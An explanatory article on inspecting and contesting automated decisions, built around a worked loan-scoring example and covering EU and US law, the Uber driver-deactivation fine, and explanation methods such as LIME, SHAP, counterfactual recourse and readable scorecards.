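# Inspecting and steering automated decisions: what algorithmic transparency can technically achieve

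## What inspecting and steering an automated decision involves

Algorithmic transparency is the principle that people who use, regulate or are affected by a computer system should be able to see what influences its decisions. Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska named the principle in 2016, in an article on algorithms in journalism, but the concern goes back to the 1970s, when lenders began to score consumers by computer. Software now does much of the sorting that clerks and managers used to do. Employers use it to rank job applicants, welfare offices to pick out claims for fraud checks, and online platforms to suspend workers and remove posts.

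An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely determines, from data about that person. The *affected person* is the one the decision is about, and the *operator* is the organisation that uses the software. An *auditor* is an outsider who examines the system on other people's behalf, such as a regulator, a court's expert or a researcher.

Inspecting an automated decision means finding out how the system reached it. Steering means changing what the system decides, by correcting its inputs, settings or internal values, or by overriding its output. Either is possible without the other. A borrower may know exactly why a bank refused her and still be unable to change the result. A support desk may restore a driver's account without the driver ever learning what went wrong.

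### A loan decision, stage by stage

Take a lender that decides on small loans with this formula:

score = −1 + 0.1 × income − 0.15 × debt − 0.5 × missed payments

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the lender approves every application that scores above 0. One applicant has an income of 30, debts of 12 and two missed payments on record. Her score is −1 + 3 − 1.8 − 1 = −0.8, so the lender refuses her. A standard conversion, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into an estimated probability that she will repay, which comes to 0.31. A score of 0 corresponds to 0.5. (Real lenders want far better than even odds; these numbers keep the arithmetic easy.)

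The decision begins before the formula is applied. Suppose a credit bureau records that a payment due on the 1st arrived on the 9th. Someone at the lender has to decide whether eight days late counts as "missed", how many years back to look, and whether income includes overtime. These choices produce the *features*, the recorded facts that the model takes as input. A mistake at this stage leads to a wrong answer even when the formula is calculated correctly.

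The model consists of the constant and the three multipliers, called *weights*, which a lender would normally obtain by fitting the formula to past loans. The model produces the *score*, and a separate cut-off, the *threshold*, turns that score into yes or no. The threshold reflects how much risk the lender will accept and can't be determined from data about the applicant. A human may then review the outcome.

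| Stage | In the loan example | What the lender could show the applicant | What an auditor would also need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Credit bureau entries, payslips | Her own entries and the source of each | Error rates across many people's records |
| Features | Income 30, debt 12, two missed payments | The three values and the rule for counting a payment as missed | Signs that a feature stands in for sex or ethnic origin |
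| Model | The constant and three weights | The formula, or a summary of what counted for and against her | The formula, the past loans behind it and the test results |
| Score and threshold | −0.8 against 0 | Both numbers | Everyone's scores, and the grounds for choosing 0 |
| Outcome | Refusal | The refusal, and the fact that software produced it | Approval rates for different groups |
| Human review | An employee rereads the file | Who looked, and what that person had power to change | How often reviewers depart from the score |

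The operator can in principle see every row, unless it buys its scores from another company, as is common in credit. An auditor's view depends on the access the operator grants. With *black-box access*, an auditor can only submit inputs, such as invented applications, and look at the outputs. *White-box access* also lets the auditor see the model's parameters and internal values.

A large neural network also turns numbers into a score, but it uses millions or billions of weights arranged in layers. Each layer recombines the results of the one before, so no single weight stands for income or debt. An engineer can print out every weight and still be unable to tell from them why a particular applicant scored −0.8.

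Much of the disagreement about transparency starts from that difference. Some researchers keep the complex model and use a separate method afterwards to produce a *post-hoc explanation*, usually by varying the model's inputs and observing its outputs. For decisions that matter to people, others would allow only a *readable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation.

### Ways to change the result

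The applicant needs to raise her score by slightly more than 0.8 to pass. The first possibility is that her record is wrong. If one of the two missed payments belongs to somebody else, correcting the entry raises her score to −0.3, which is still too low. If neither is hers, correcting both raises it to 0.2, and she gets the loan. *Contestation* means challenging a decision as wrong, with evidence, so that the operator reverses it. An error in the data is the clearest ground for doing so.

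If the record is right, she can change her circumstances and apply again. She would be approved with an income above 38, debts below about 6.67, or a smaller change in both. For example, paying off 3,000 euros and earning 4,000 more would bring her to 0.05. This route is called *recourse*, and it accepts that the present decision was correct. She cannot undo the missed payments, which stop counting only once they are older than the lender's rule covers.

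Only the lender can make the other changes. An employee can override the output and approve the loan despite the score of −0.8, but the model would still reject the next applicant with an identical file. Lowering the threshold to −1 would approve her and everyone else who scores between −1 and 0, including people whose estimated chance of repaying is only 0.27. The lender can also retrain or edit the model. Halving the weight on missed payments would raise her score only to −0.3, which is not enough for approval, while deleting that feature would raise it to 0.2. With a formula this small, anyone can work out beforehand who would gain or lose from such an edit, but in a neural network, a change meant for one kind of case can alter the scores of others in ways the engineers did not foresee.

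The affected person can use at most two of these ways to change a decision, and even correcting a record requires whoever keeps it to cooperate. The law has therefore concentrated on what operators must tell people and when they must let a human reconsider the decision.

### What operators have to show

The American rule for credit is the oldest and most specific. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an applicant to state the principal reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. It expressly rules out the explanations that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or that her score was too low.

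Even a completely readable model leaves some choice about what to call the principal reasons for a refusal. In the loan formula, debt takes away the most points, 1.8. But the official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing the refused applicant with applicants who only just passed. If those applicants have on average an income of 32, debts of 11 and one missed payment, they score 0.05, and the refused applicant falls behind them by 0.5 on missed payments, 0.2 on income and 0.15 on debt. Missed payments now come first and debt comes last, although the formula and the applicant are the same. Regulation B does not require the lender to disclose the weights or reconsider the decision.

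Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the operator must still offer human intervention, a chance to express a view and a way to contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article specifies how much information is meaningful, or which company makes the decision when one computes the score and another rejects the customer.

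A German case raised the first of those questions. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The bank could not explain the calculation because it had never seen it. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself the automated decision, because a low score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases. The duty to explain therefore applies to the company that has the formula, at least where the score plays a determining role.

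A court case in Vienna raised the question of what that company must then disclose. A mobile operator had refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. A court-appointed expert thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had computed by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

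In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that right. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. A lender with a three-feature formula could probably comply by disclosing it with a sentence or two of comment. The ruling matters more for complicated models, because their operators cannot use complexity as a reason to explain nothing.

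Under the judgment, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data cannot decide for itself what to withhold. It must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the affected person receives. An Austrian provision that excluded access as a rule wherever a business secret was at stake was incompatible with this requirement. Under this procedure, the person gets a short explanation, while an official may see the full workings.

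Two newer EU laws also cover decisions that are only partly automated. The first is the Consumer Credit Directive, *Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225* (European Parliament and Council, 2023). *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (APA-OTS, 2026) reported from Austria that the directive's rules took effect across Europe on 20 November 2026. If a credit check involves any automated processing, the consumer may ask for human intervention, which includes a comprehensible explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her own view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. This is the most useful of these provisions for a loan applicant because it pairs the explanation with a person who can act on it.

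The second is Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems, even if a person signs them. The affected person may demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) quotes this wording alongside the GDPR's.

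It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does not change Article 86, but it postpones to 2 December 2027 the rules on the systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. Those rules include Article 6(2), the provision that makes these systems high-risk. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but the category it depends on has no legal effect until December 2027. A claimant could argue that being on the Annex III list is enough, but the more natural reading is that the right has no practical effect until then. Even after that, a system already on the market by 2 December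 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Drivers who could do neither

The largest case so far under Article 22 concerns Uber drivers in France who lost access to work when the company's software deactivated their accounts between 2018 and 2022. The software blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and could block them permanently if their ratings stayed low. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, filed a collective complaint with the French data protection authority, which passed it to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

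In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. It found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers and had not told them enough about this, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The French authority CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has since stopped the practices and appealed, so no court has yet confirmed the fine.

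The drivers were in a worse position than the loan applicant at nearly every stage. The main inputs were other people's ratings and the company's suspicions, which a driver could hardly correct. The blocks came "without warning", according to the Dutch authority's deputy chair, quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), so drivers had no chance to improve their ratings first. No employee reviewed the software's output before it closed an account, so nobody could override it before the driver lost income, and the fine came six years after the complaint.

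Some drivers had got further by suing. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, recounts two earlier sets of claims in the Netherlands. In one, six drivers used their right of access to ask how Uber's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the company to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. In the other, four drivers challenged deactivations for suspected fraud. Uber had reviewers in that process, but a person who can only confirm the software's output does not count as human review, and for three of the four drivers the court found no proof that the reviewers had enough information or authority to change the outcome.

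These rights may shrink under changes to the GDPR that the European Commission has proposed in its Digital Omnibus package. The Council of the EU announced in October that the member states had agreed their position on the package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Turki reports that two researchers for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, reassessed the Uber cases as if the Commission's text were already law. They concluded that a company could more easily resist a request for data by arguing that the driver wanted evidence for an employment dispute, and could more easily defend automated fraud checks as necessary to the contract, even where a human could have made the decision. This is a trade union body's forecast about a text still under negotiation, but the mechanism is plausible because the drivers' cases began with data that only Uber held.

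### Four tests for any method

Laws of this kind require operators to explain their decisions but don't specify how. Researchers have proposed many techniques, and four questions help to compare them.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. An explanation can be clear but wrong. CK, for example, received a favourable score and a remark about equal weighting, neither of which explained the refusal.

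A reason may be faithful to the decision but of little use to the person affected. For example, "two missed payments" helps an applicant who can show that one of them is a mistake, but an applicant whose record is correct can only wait.

The Vienna court worried that if no outsider can verify an explanation, operators may supply false ones and the right of access becomes worthless. The expert's list of other people's scores and the CJEU's rule that disputed material goes to an authority or a judge are different attempts to solve this problem.

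Disclosure can give away sensitive information. The list would have exposed other customers' data, and the agency's competitors would like to have the formula. Disclosure can also help people game the system. An applicant who knows the loan formula could move 6,000 euros of debt into a relative's name for a week, score 0.1 and get the loan without being any more likely to repay it.

The two remedies proposed in CK's case have nearly opposite strengths and weaknesses. The expert's package of formula, values and other people's scores would be faithful and easy to check, but it would disclose nearly everything and be of little use to someone who cannot read a formula. The sentence "with debts below 6,670 euros you would have been approved" discloses very little and the applicant can act on it immediately, but she has no way of knowing whether it is true.

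## The case for explaining a model from its inputs and outputs

A lender could tell a refused applicant "with debts below 6,670 euros you would have been approved" whether the decision came from a neural network or a three-feature formula, because the explanation doesn't mention weights or layers. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued more generally that an applicant can understand why the decision went against her, find grounds to contest it, and learn what would bring a different result next time, all without learning the model's internal logic.

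The argument starts from the person who receives the explanation. A modern network can have more than ten million parameters, and people hold around seven items in working memory, so an account of the internals that is both complete and comprehensible may not exist. But a loan applicant can use a statement of how the decision depended on facts about her. Wachter and colleagues borrowed this form of explanation from the philosophy of knowledge, where one can explain a belief by naming something without which the believer would not have held it. Such an explanation can be correct even if the belief is foolish. If a model marked down everyone born in January, "with a February birthday you would have got the loan" would correctly explain a bad policy, and it would be more useful to the applicant's lawyer than a list of the model's weights.

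Operators can keep the model closed to protect their trade secrets. A counterfactual reveals only a fact or two per decision, although an outsider who collects enough of them can learn much about the model. Wachter and colleagues therefore proposed that operators supply a counterfactual with every automated decision, favourable or not. They read the GDPR as containing no binding right to an explanation. The CJEU has since found such a right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and the kind of explanation it suggested is close to the one they proposed.

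Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had already reached a similar view for engineering reasons. Many of the best models were unreadable, and a method that needed only inputs and outputs would work on all of them, including models nobody had built yet. It could also find faults hidden by a high accuracy score, without anyone examining the model's internals. One classifier in their experiments sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% right on posts outside its training data. Their method showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group.

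### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro and colleagues called their method LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The software takes the case in question and makes several thousand altered copies, for example by deleting random words from a text or changing the figures in a loan file. It runs every copy through the model and records the output. Each copy then gets a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how far the neighbourhood extends. Finally the software fits a linear model g to the copies, with a limit on how many features g may use, by minimising

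Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the real model's output for copy z. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

The loan formula is already linear, so LIME recovers its weights of 0.1 for income, −0.15 for debt and −0.5 for missed payments. The estimated probability of repayment is a curve, so LIME approximates it with a straight line near the applicant's 0.31. That line rises by about 2.1 percentage points for each extra thousand euros of income, and falls by 3.2 points for each extra thousand of debt and 10.7 for each missed payment. These slopes describe the effect of a small change, and comparing them is awkward because one missed payment and one thousand euros are different units.

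LIME takes little compute. With 5,000 copies, a laptop in 2016 could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds, though an image network took about ten minutes. LIME's weakness is that it fits a straight line, which cannot match a model that bends sharply even near the case. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested measuring how well the line fits and reporting the result with the explanation. The choice of σ also matters, because a wide neighbourhood includes applicants who have little in common with the one who asked.

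### Dividing the score among the features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to a model's input features under the name SHAP. They showed that LIME and five other methods produce the same kind of explanation, a baseline plus one number per feature. Within that family, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the numbers add up to the model's actual output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

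The calculation begins with the average score of all applicants. The software then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and notes how far each moves the expected score. The order can matter. Suppose a lender deducts one point from people who have both high debts and a missed payment, and nothing for either alone. Compared with someone who has neither, revealing the debts first changes nothing and the missed payment then costs a whole point; in the opposite order the debts take all the blame. Averaging over the two orders gives each half a point. In general, the share of feature i is

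φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where F is the set of all features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Thirty features already have more than a billion subsets, so software usually estimates the result from samples or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. One of Lundberg and Lee's estimators, Kernel SHAP, is a LIME-style regression with the weights chosen so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values.

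For a linear model with independent features, the order makes no difference and the formula simplifies to weight × (value − average). Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 40, debts of 8 and 0.5 missed payments, which gives a baseline score of 1.55. The refused applicant's income accounts for 0.1 × (30 − 40) = −1.0, her debts for −0.15 × (12 − 8) = −0.6, and her missed payments for −0.5 × (2 − 0.5) = −0.75. Together they lower her score from 1.55 to −0.8, and income looks like the main reason.

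This is the third main reason for the same refusal:

| Compared with | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on every feature | +3.0 | −1.8 | −1.0 | Debt |
| Applicants who only just passed | −0.2 | −0.15 | −0.5 | Missed payments |
| The average applicant (SHAP) | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.75 | Income |

All the arithmetic is right. The rows differ only in the comparison, and somebody at the lender has to choose it.

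The software can fill in the features it has not yet revealed with values from any applicant, or only from applicants who resemble this one in the features already revealed. The two versions give the same result only if the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods. Say that better-paid applicants tend to borrow more, by 200 euros for each extra thousand of income. Learning that the applicant earns 30 then also lowers her expected debt from 8 to 6, and when income is revealed first, it accounts for −0.7 instead of −1.0. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions and that users should report the ones they made, although a refusal letter has little room for that.

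### Searching for the nearest approval

Attributions divide up the score the applicant received. A counterfactual search looks for a different file, as close as possible to hers, that would have passed. Wachter and colleagues write the task as

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is her file, x′ the altered file, y′ the score she wants and d the distance between the files. The first term penalises an x′ whose score differs from y′. The software solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough. It repeats the search from several random starting points because a single run can get stuck, and the end points can serve as alternative suggestions. Their version used a standard training algorithm that follows the model's gradients, so it requires more than black-box access. Other searches need only inputs and outputs.

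To measure distance, they recommend dividing the size of the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people, and adding up the results. Minimizing this sum tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the resulting explanation short.

For the loan applicant, the candidates are an income above 38, debts below about 6.67 (both worked out earlier) and a record with no missed payments. If incomes typically vary by 10 and debts by 4, the income change has a distance of 0.8 and the debt change 1.33, so the software would report the income change. If debts vary by 8, it would report the debt change instead. The formula doesn't work for missed payments, because an average of 0.5 means that at least half of the applicants have none. The typical variation is therefore zero, and the lender has to put in some other number.

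Wachter and colleagues tried the search on a small network, with 941 weights, that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a plain squared distance, the search produced impossible students, including one with a grade average of 8.4 and others with a race of 0.3 or −0.4, when the only valid values were 0 and 1. The results made sense after they restricted race to those two values and switched to the recommended distance. Two of the five results showed that both black students would have received an average prediction if they had been white and had scored somewhat better on the exam, which is evidence of discrimination obtained without inspecting the model's internals. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

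A counterfactual also holds only while the rest of the file stays the same. If the applicant pays her debts down to 6,000 euros but a third missed payment appears on her file, she scores −0.4 and is refused again. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish five types of counterfactual and find that nearly all existing tools produce this conditional type. They also prove that no method can return, in every case, a set of new values that guarantees a different decision whatever else the file contains.

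### From a different file to a feasible step

"If you had been white" may help a student to sue, but it's useless as advice. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore restricted the search to actions a person can take:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approved and a ∈ A(x)

The set A(x) contains the permitted changes. It excludes changes to age, lets someone gain a doctorate but not lose one, and allows only whole numbers of credit cards. The difficulty of a change can be measured, for instance, by how many percentiles of the population the person has to climb. The method lists several solutions in a table called a flipset. In one example, a refused applicant could go from five credit cards to three, cut her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings and a retirement account.

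For linear models, standard optimisation software can solve this exactly, in under a tenth of a second in their experiments, and it can prove when no permitted action would work. An ordinary counterfactual search may find no such action even when one exists. For example, an applicant with an income of 30, no debts and five missed payments scores −0.5 and needs an income above 35 to be approved. If the lender treats a rise of more than 10% as unrealistic, the software certifies that she has no recourse until her record ages. Regulators could use such certificates to count the people a model leaves without recourse, though the count depends on the limits set in A(x).

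Changing one feature often changes others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a man with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank, whose lender requires salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people in his position save 30% of their salary. Then $22,500 of his balance comes from his salary and $2,500 from elsewhere. At a salary of $85,000, he would save $25,500 and his balance would be $28,000, so he would reach exactly $225,000 with a raise of $10,000 instead of the $25,000 in the first counterfactual.

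Karimi and colleagues turn this into a general procedure that infers what is particular to the person from their present file, imposes each possible action, recomputes everything it affects, and chooses the least demanding action that changes the decision. They prove that changing just the features named in a counterfactual reliably produces the file it describes only if those features influence no others.

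The error can go the other way. Suppose the loan applicant reads that an income above 38 would have been enough, and borrows 6,000 euros for a car so that she can take a job paying 39. The new debt offsets her higher income, and her score is −0.8 again.

Causal recourse requires a full model of how income, savings and debt affect one another, with no hidden common causes, and lenders don't have one. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causal models out because accurate ones are hard to build and even harder to explain to a layperson. Someone checking her file for mistakes doesn't need one anyway, since a typing error in her debts doesn't change her income. This reasoning holds for contesting a decision, but Karimi and colleagues have the stronger argument on recourse, even if a lender can apply it only roughly, by warning people that a new loan will count against them.

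### Scores against the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives a right to an explanation, does not specify a method. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to work out which explainable AI (XAI) methods would fit. They read Article 86 as requiring explanations that include all the features that mattered and no others, stay stable when the input changes slightly, resist manipulation to some extent, and are short. They then rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on such properties, weighted the ratings by how strictly the law demands each property, and averaged them into a score between 0 and 1.

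SHAP came first for Article 86 with 0.80, ahead of Anchors, a method that returns short if-then rules, with 0.68. Their formula and ratings give these results for the main methods described above, with a tool called DiCE standing for counterfactual search:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
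| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The ranking is a structured expert opinion. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT propose the first ratings, then revised every one against the literature, and they warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance. SHAP's full marks for faithfulness apply to exact Shapley values, which operators of large models seldom compute. Other researchers dispute whether even exact values give the real reasons for a decision. DiCE loses most of its points on stability because a second run can return different suggestions, though Wachter and colleagues regarded that variety as an advantage. Most importantly, none of the rated properties covers whether the person can act on the explanation, which is the main strength of counterfactuals. LIME's last place among the nine methods that can explain individual decisions is easier to accept, because it scores below SHAP on both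 faithfulness and robustness and its explanations are no shorter.

### What refused applicants receive

For decades, American lenders have had to send refused applicants the reasons for the decision, so their letters show which of these methods remain in use. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the non-profit FinRegLab drew up with large banks, describes a shift towards Shapley values. Some companies had earlier built a second, linear model to imitate the real one across all applicants, and then explained that model instead. The framework rejects this method as too inaccurate for refusal letters.

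Once the attributions are computed, the lender still has several decisions to make. A machine-learning model may contain many variants of one idea, such as late payments now and late payments in the past six months, so banks often add their shares together under a single reason. Grouping can change how the reasons rank. If the lender in the loan example combined debts and missed payments as "credit history", that reason would account for −1.35 and overtake income. Staff then choose the wording. "Number of credit lines" doesn't tell an applicant whether she has too many or too few, so some lenders add the direction. *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, from the lending company Upstart, describes the same sequence: computing SHAP values, grouping similar features, ranking by harm to the applicant, and adding a direction such as "high balances". Regulators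 discourage giving more than four or five reasons.

The lender also chooses the comparison group. The official commentary on Regulation B allows comparison with all applicants or with those who only just passed, so two banks using the loan formula could lawfully give the same woman different main reasons. Those examples date from 1982, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, acknowledges in its *Innovation spotlight providing adverse action notices when using AI ML models* that how they apply to current AI models may be uncertain. But the bureau told lenders in a May 2026 circular that a complex or proprietary model does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons, as Liput (2026) reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*.

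The woman in the loan example would therefore read something like "income too low, missed payments, debts too high". The lender doesn't have to mention 38 or 6.67, or explain how the reasons counted. According to Upstart's *What Is an Adverse Action Letter And What to Do Next*, if the lender used a credit report, the letter also says that she can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute errors in it. That gives her a reasonable start on contesting the missed payments. The letter offers little help with recourse, and it may mislead her.

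Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, call the problem "reasons without recourse". They trained a model on a public credit dataset and examined one refused applicant. The four features with the largest SHAP values included her age, which she couldn't change, and her use of existing credit, which would not have led to approval however she changed it. None of the four could have got her approved, but two other features could: monthly income and having several credit lines. Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by the share of permitted changes that would lead to approval. If the loan applicant could lower her debts to any whole number of thousands from 11 down to 0, seven of the twelve values would get her the loan, a score of 0.58. If she could raise her income to any whole number of thousands from 31 to 40, two of the ten values would, a score of 0.2.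 Missed payments score 0, so debt ranks first, although it ranked last under SHAP.

A lender could not send her this list instead. FinRegLab points out that American law requires lenders to give every principal reason for a refusal, including those the applicant cannot change, so her missed payments would have to stay in the letter.

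## The case for using only models that people can read

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search all leave the lender's model unchanged. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that lenders and others who make high-stakes decisions should instead use models that people can read, so that the calculation itself explains the decision.

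Her main argument is that an explanation of an unreadable model must be wrong somewhere if the lender still needs the model. The explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it imitated the original perfectly, the lender could discard the original and decide with the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong for one in ten, and a refused applicant can't tell whether she is one of them.

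Even an accurate imitation can give the wrong reasons. American courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objected that COMPAS may use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The journalists' model would then predict the scores well for reasons that COMPAS doesn't use. (That wouldn't make the scores fair, because a model can disadvantage a group without taking race as an input.)

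This argument is strongest against explanations that are themselves models, such as the straight line LIME fits. A counterfactual, such as "with debts below 6,670 euros you would have been approved", is a single statement about the output and can be exactly true of a neural network. Rudin replies that such a statement gives decision makers too little to work with, because they often know things that are not in the database. Suppose the applicant's sister offers to guarantee the loan. An employee who can read the three-feature formula sees that it doesn't count guarantors and can decide how much weight to give the offer. If the model is unreadable, the employee can't tell whether something in the file already reflects the offer. Judges have this problem with COMPAS, which leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many of them don't know about the omission.

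Long questionnaires also lead to more data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS files contain at least one error, compared with 3% of files for a model with three inputs.

### Points and rules

Scorecards are among the oldest readable models. Each fact about a person earns or loses a whole number of points, and the total decides. Multiplying the loan formula by 20 turns it into one:

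points = 2 × income − 3 × debt − 10 × missed payments

The lender approves totals above 20, and the refused applicant scores 60 − 36 − 20 = 4. People designed scorecards by hand long before machine learning. A 1928 scorecard for parole violations penalised anyone classed as a "recent immigrant". Anyone who saw the scorecard could object to that line, although being readable did not make it fair.

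The loan formula's weights convert neatly to whole numbers, but those of most fitted formulas don't, and rounding them can change decisions. If the lender had multiplied by 10 and rounded the debt weight from 1.5 to 2, the applicant would have needed more than 10 points. With both missed payments removed from her record, she would have scored only 30 − 24 = 6 and been rejected, although the original formula would have approved her.

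Rudin and her colleagues therefore search for whole-number weights directly. Their program RiskSLIM minimises

average prediction error + λ × number of features used

with every weight a whole number from −10 to 10. Ten features already allow about 17 trillion scorecards, too many to try one by one. The program replaces the error curve with straight-line lower bounds, which are easy to minimise, and tightens them until it can show that no remaining scorecard is much better. With a moderate number of features this takes minutes. One result, for predicting arrest within three years of release from prison, has five lines. Two or more prior arrests add a point, for example, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 1 means a 50% risk and a total of 4 means 95.3%.

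Rule lists and decision trees use if-then conditions instead of points. Older programs build them one condition at a time without revising earlier choices, so they can end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough. CORELS, another program from Rudin's group, minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 past loans, an extra rule has to correct at least 100 predictions to be worth adding. The program can discard a partial list, and every list that begins with it, once the errors already made push its total above that of the best complete list found so far.

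On records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS found the best list of rules in under a minute. The list predicts a new arrest only for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. According to Rudin, it is about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check the result without a computer and see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women.

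### One curve per feature

A rule list treats everyone on the same side of a cut-off alike, and the loan formula values every extra thousand euros of income equally. Additive models are more flexible. They give each feature its own curve and add up the values:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a constant and fᵢ is the curve for feature i. The loan formula is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

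An *explainable boosting machine* is an additive model that builds each feature's curve from many small decision trees. Each tree uses one feature and corrects a little of the remaining error. The software cycles through the features thousands of times, then adds up the trees for each feature. The lender can print the result as one graph or table per feature and calculate any applicant's score from them by hand.

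Suppose the lender trains such a model, and the income and debt curves come out as in the formula, but the curve for missed payments has a kink:

| Missed payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from past loans | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| After the edit | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Someone with an income of 35, debts of 10 and three missed payments scores −0.5 and is refused. A fourth missed payment would raise the score to 0.4 and get them the loan. An employee who looks at the graph will ask why, and may find that the lender used to accept people with that many missed payments only if they had a guarantor, so most of them repaid. The model has no input for guarantors. The lender can change the last value on the graph to −1.5, which lowers the score by 0.9 for everyone with four or more missed payments and leaves all other scores unchanged.

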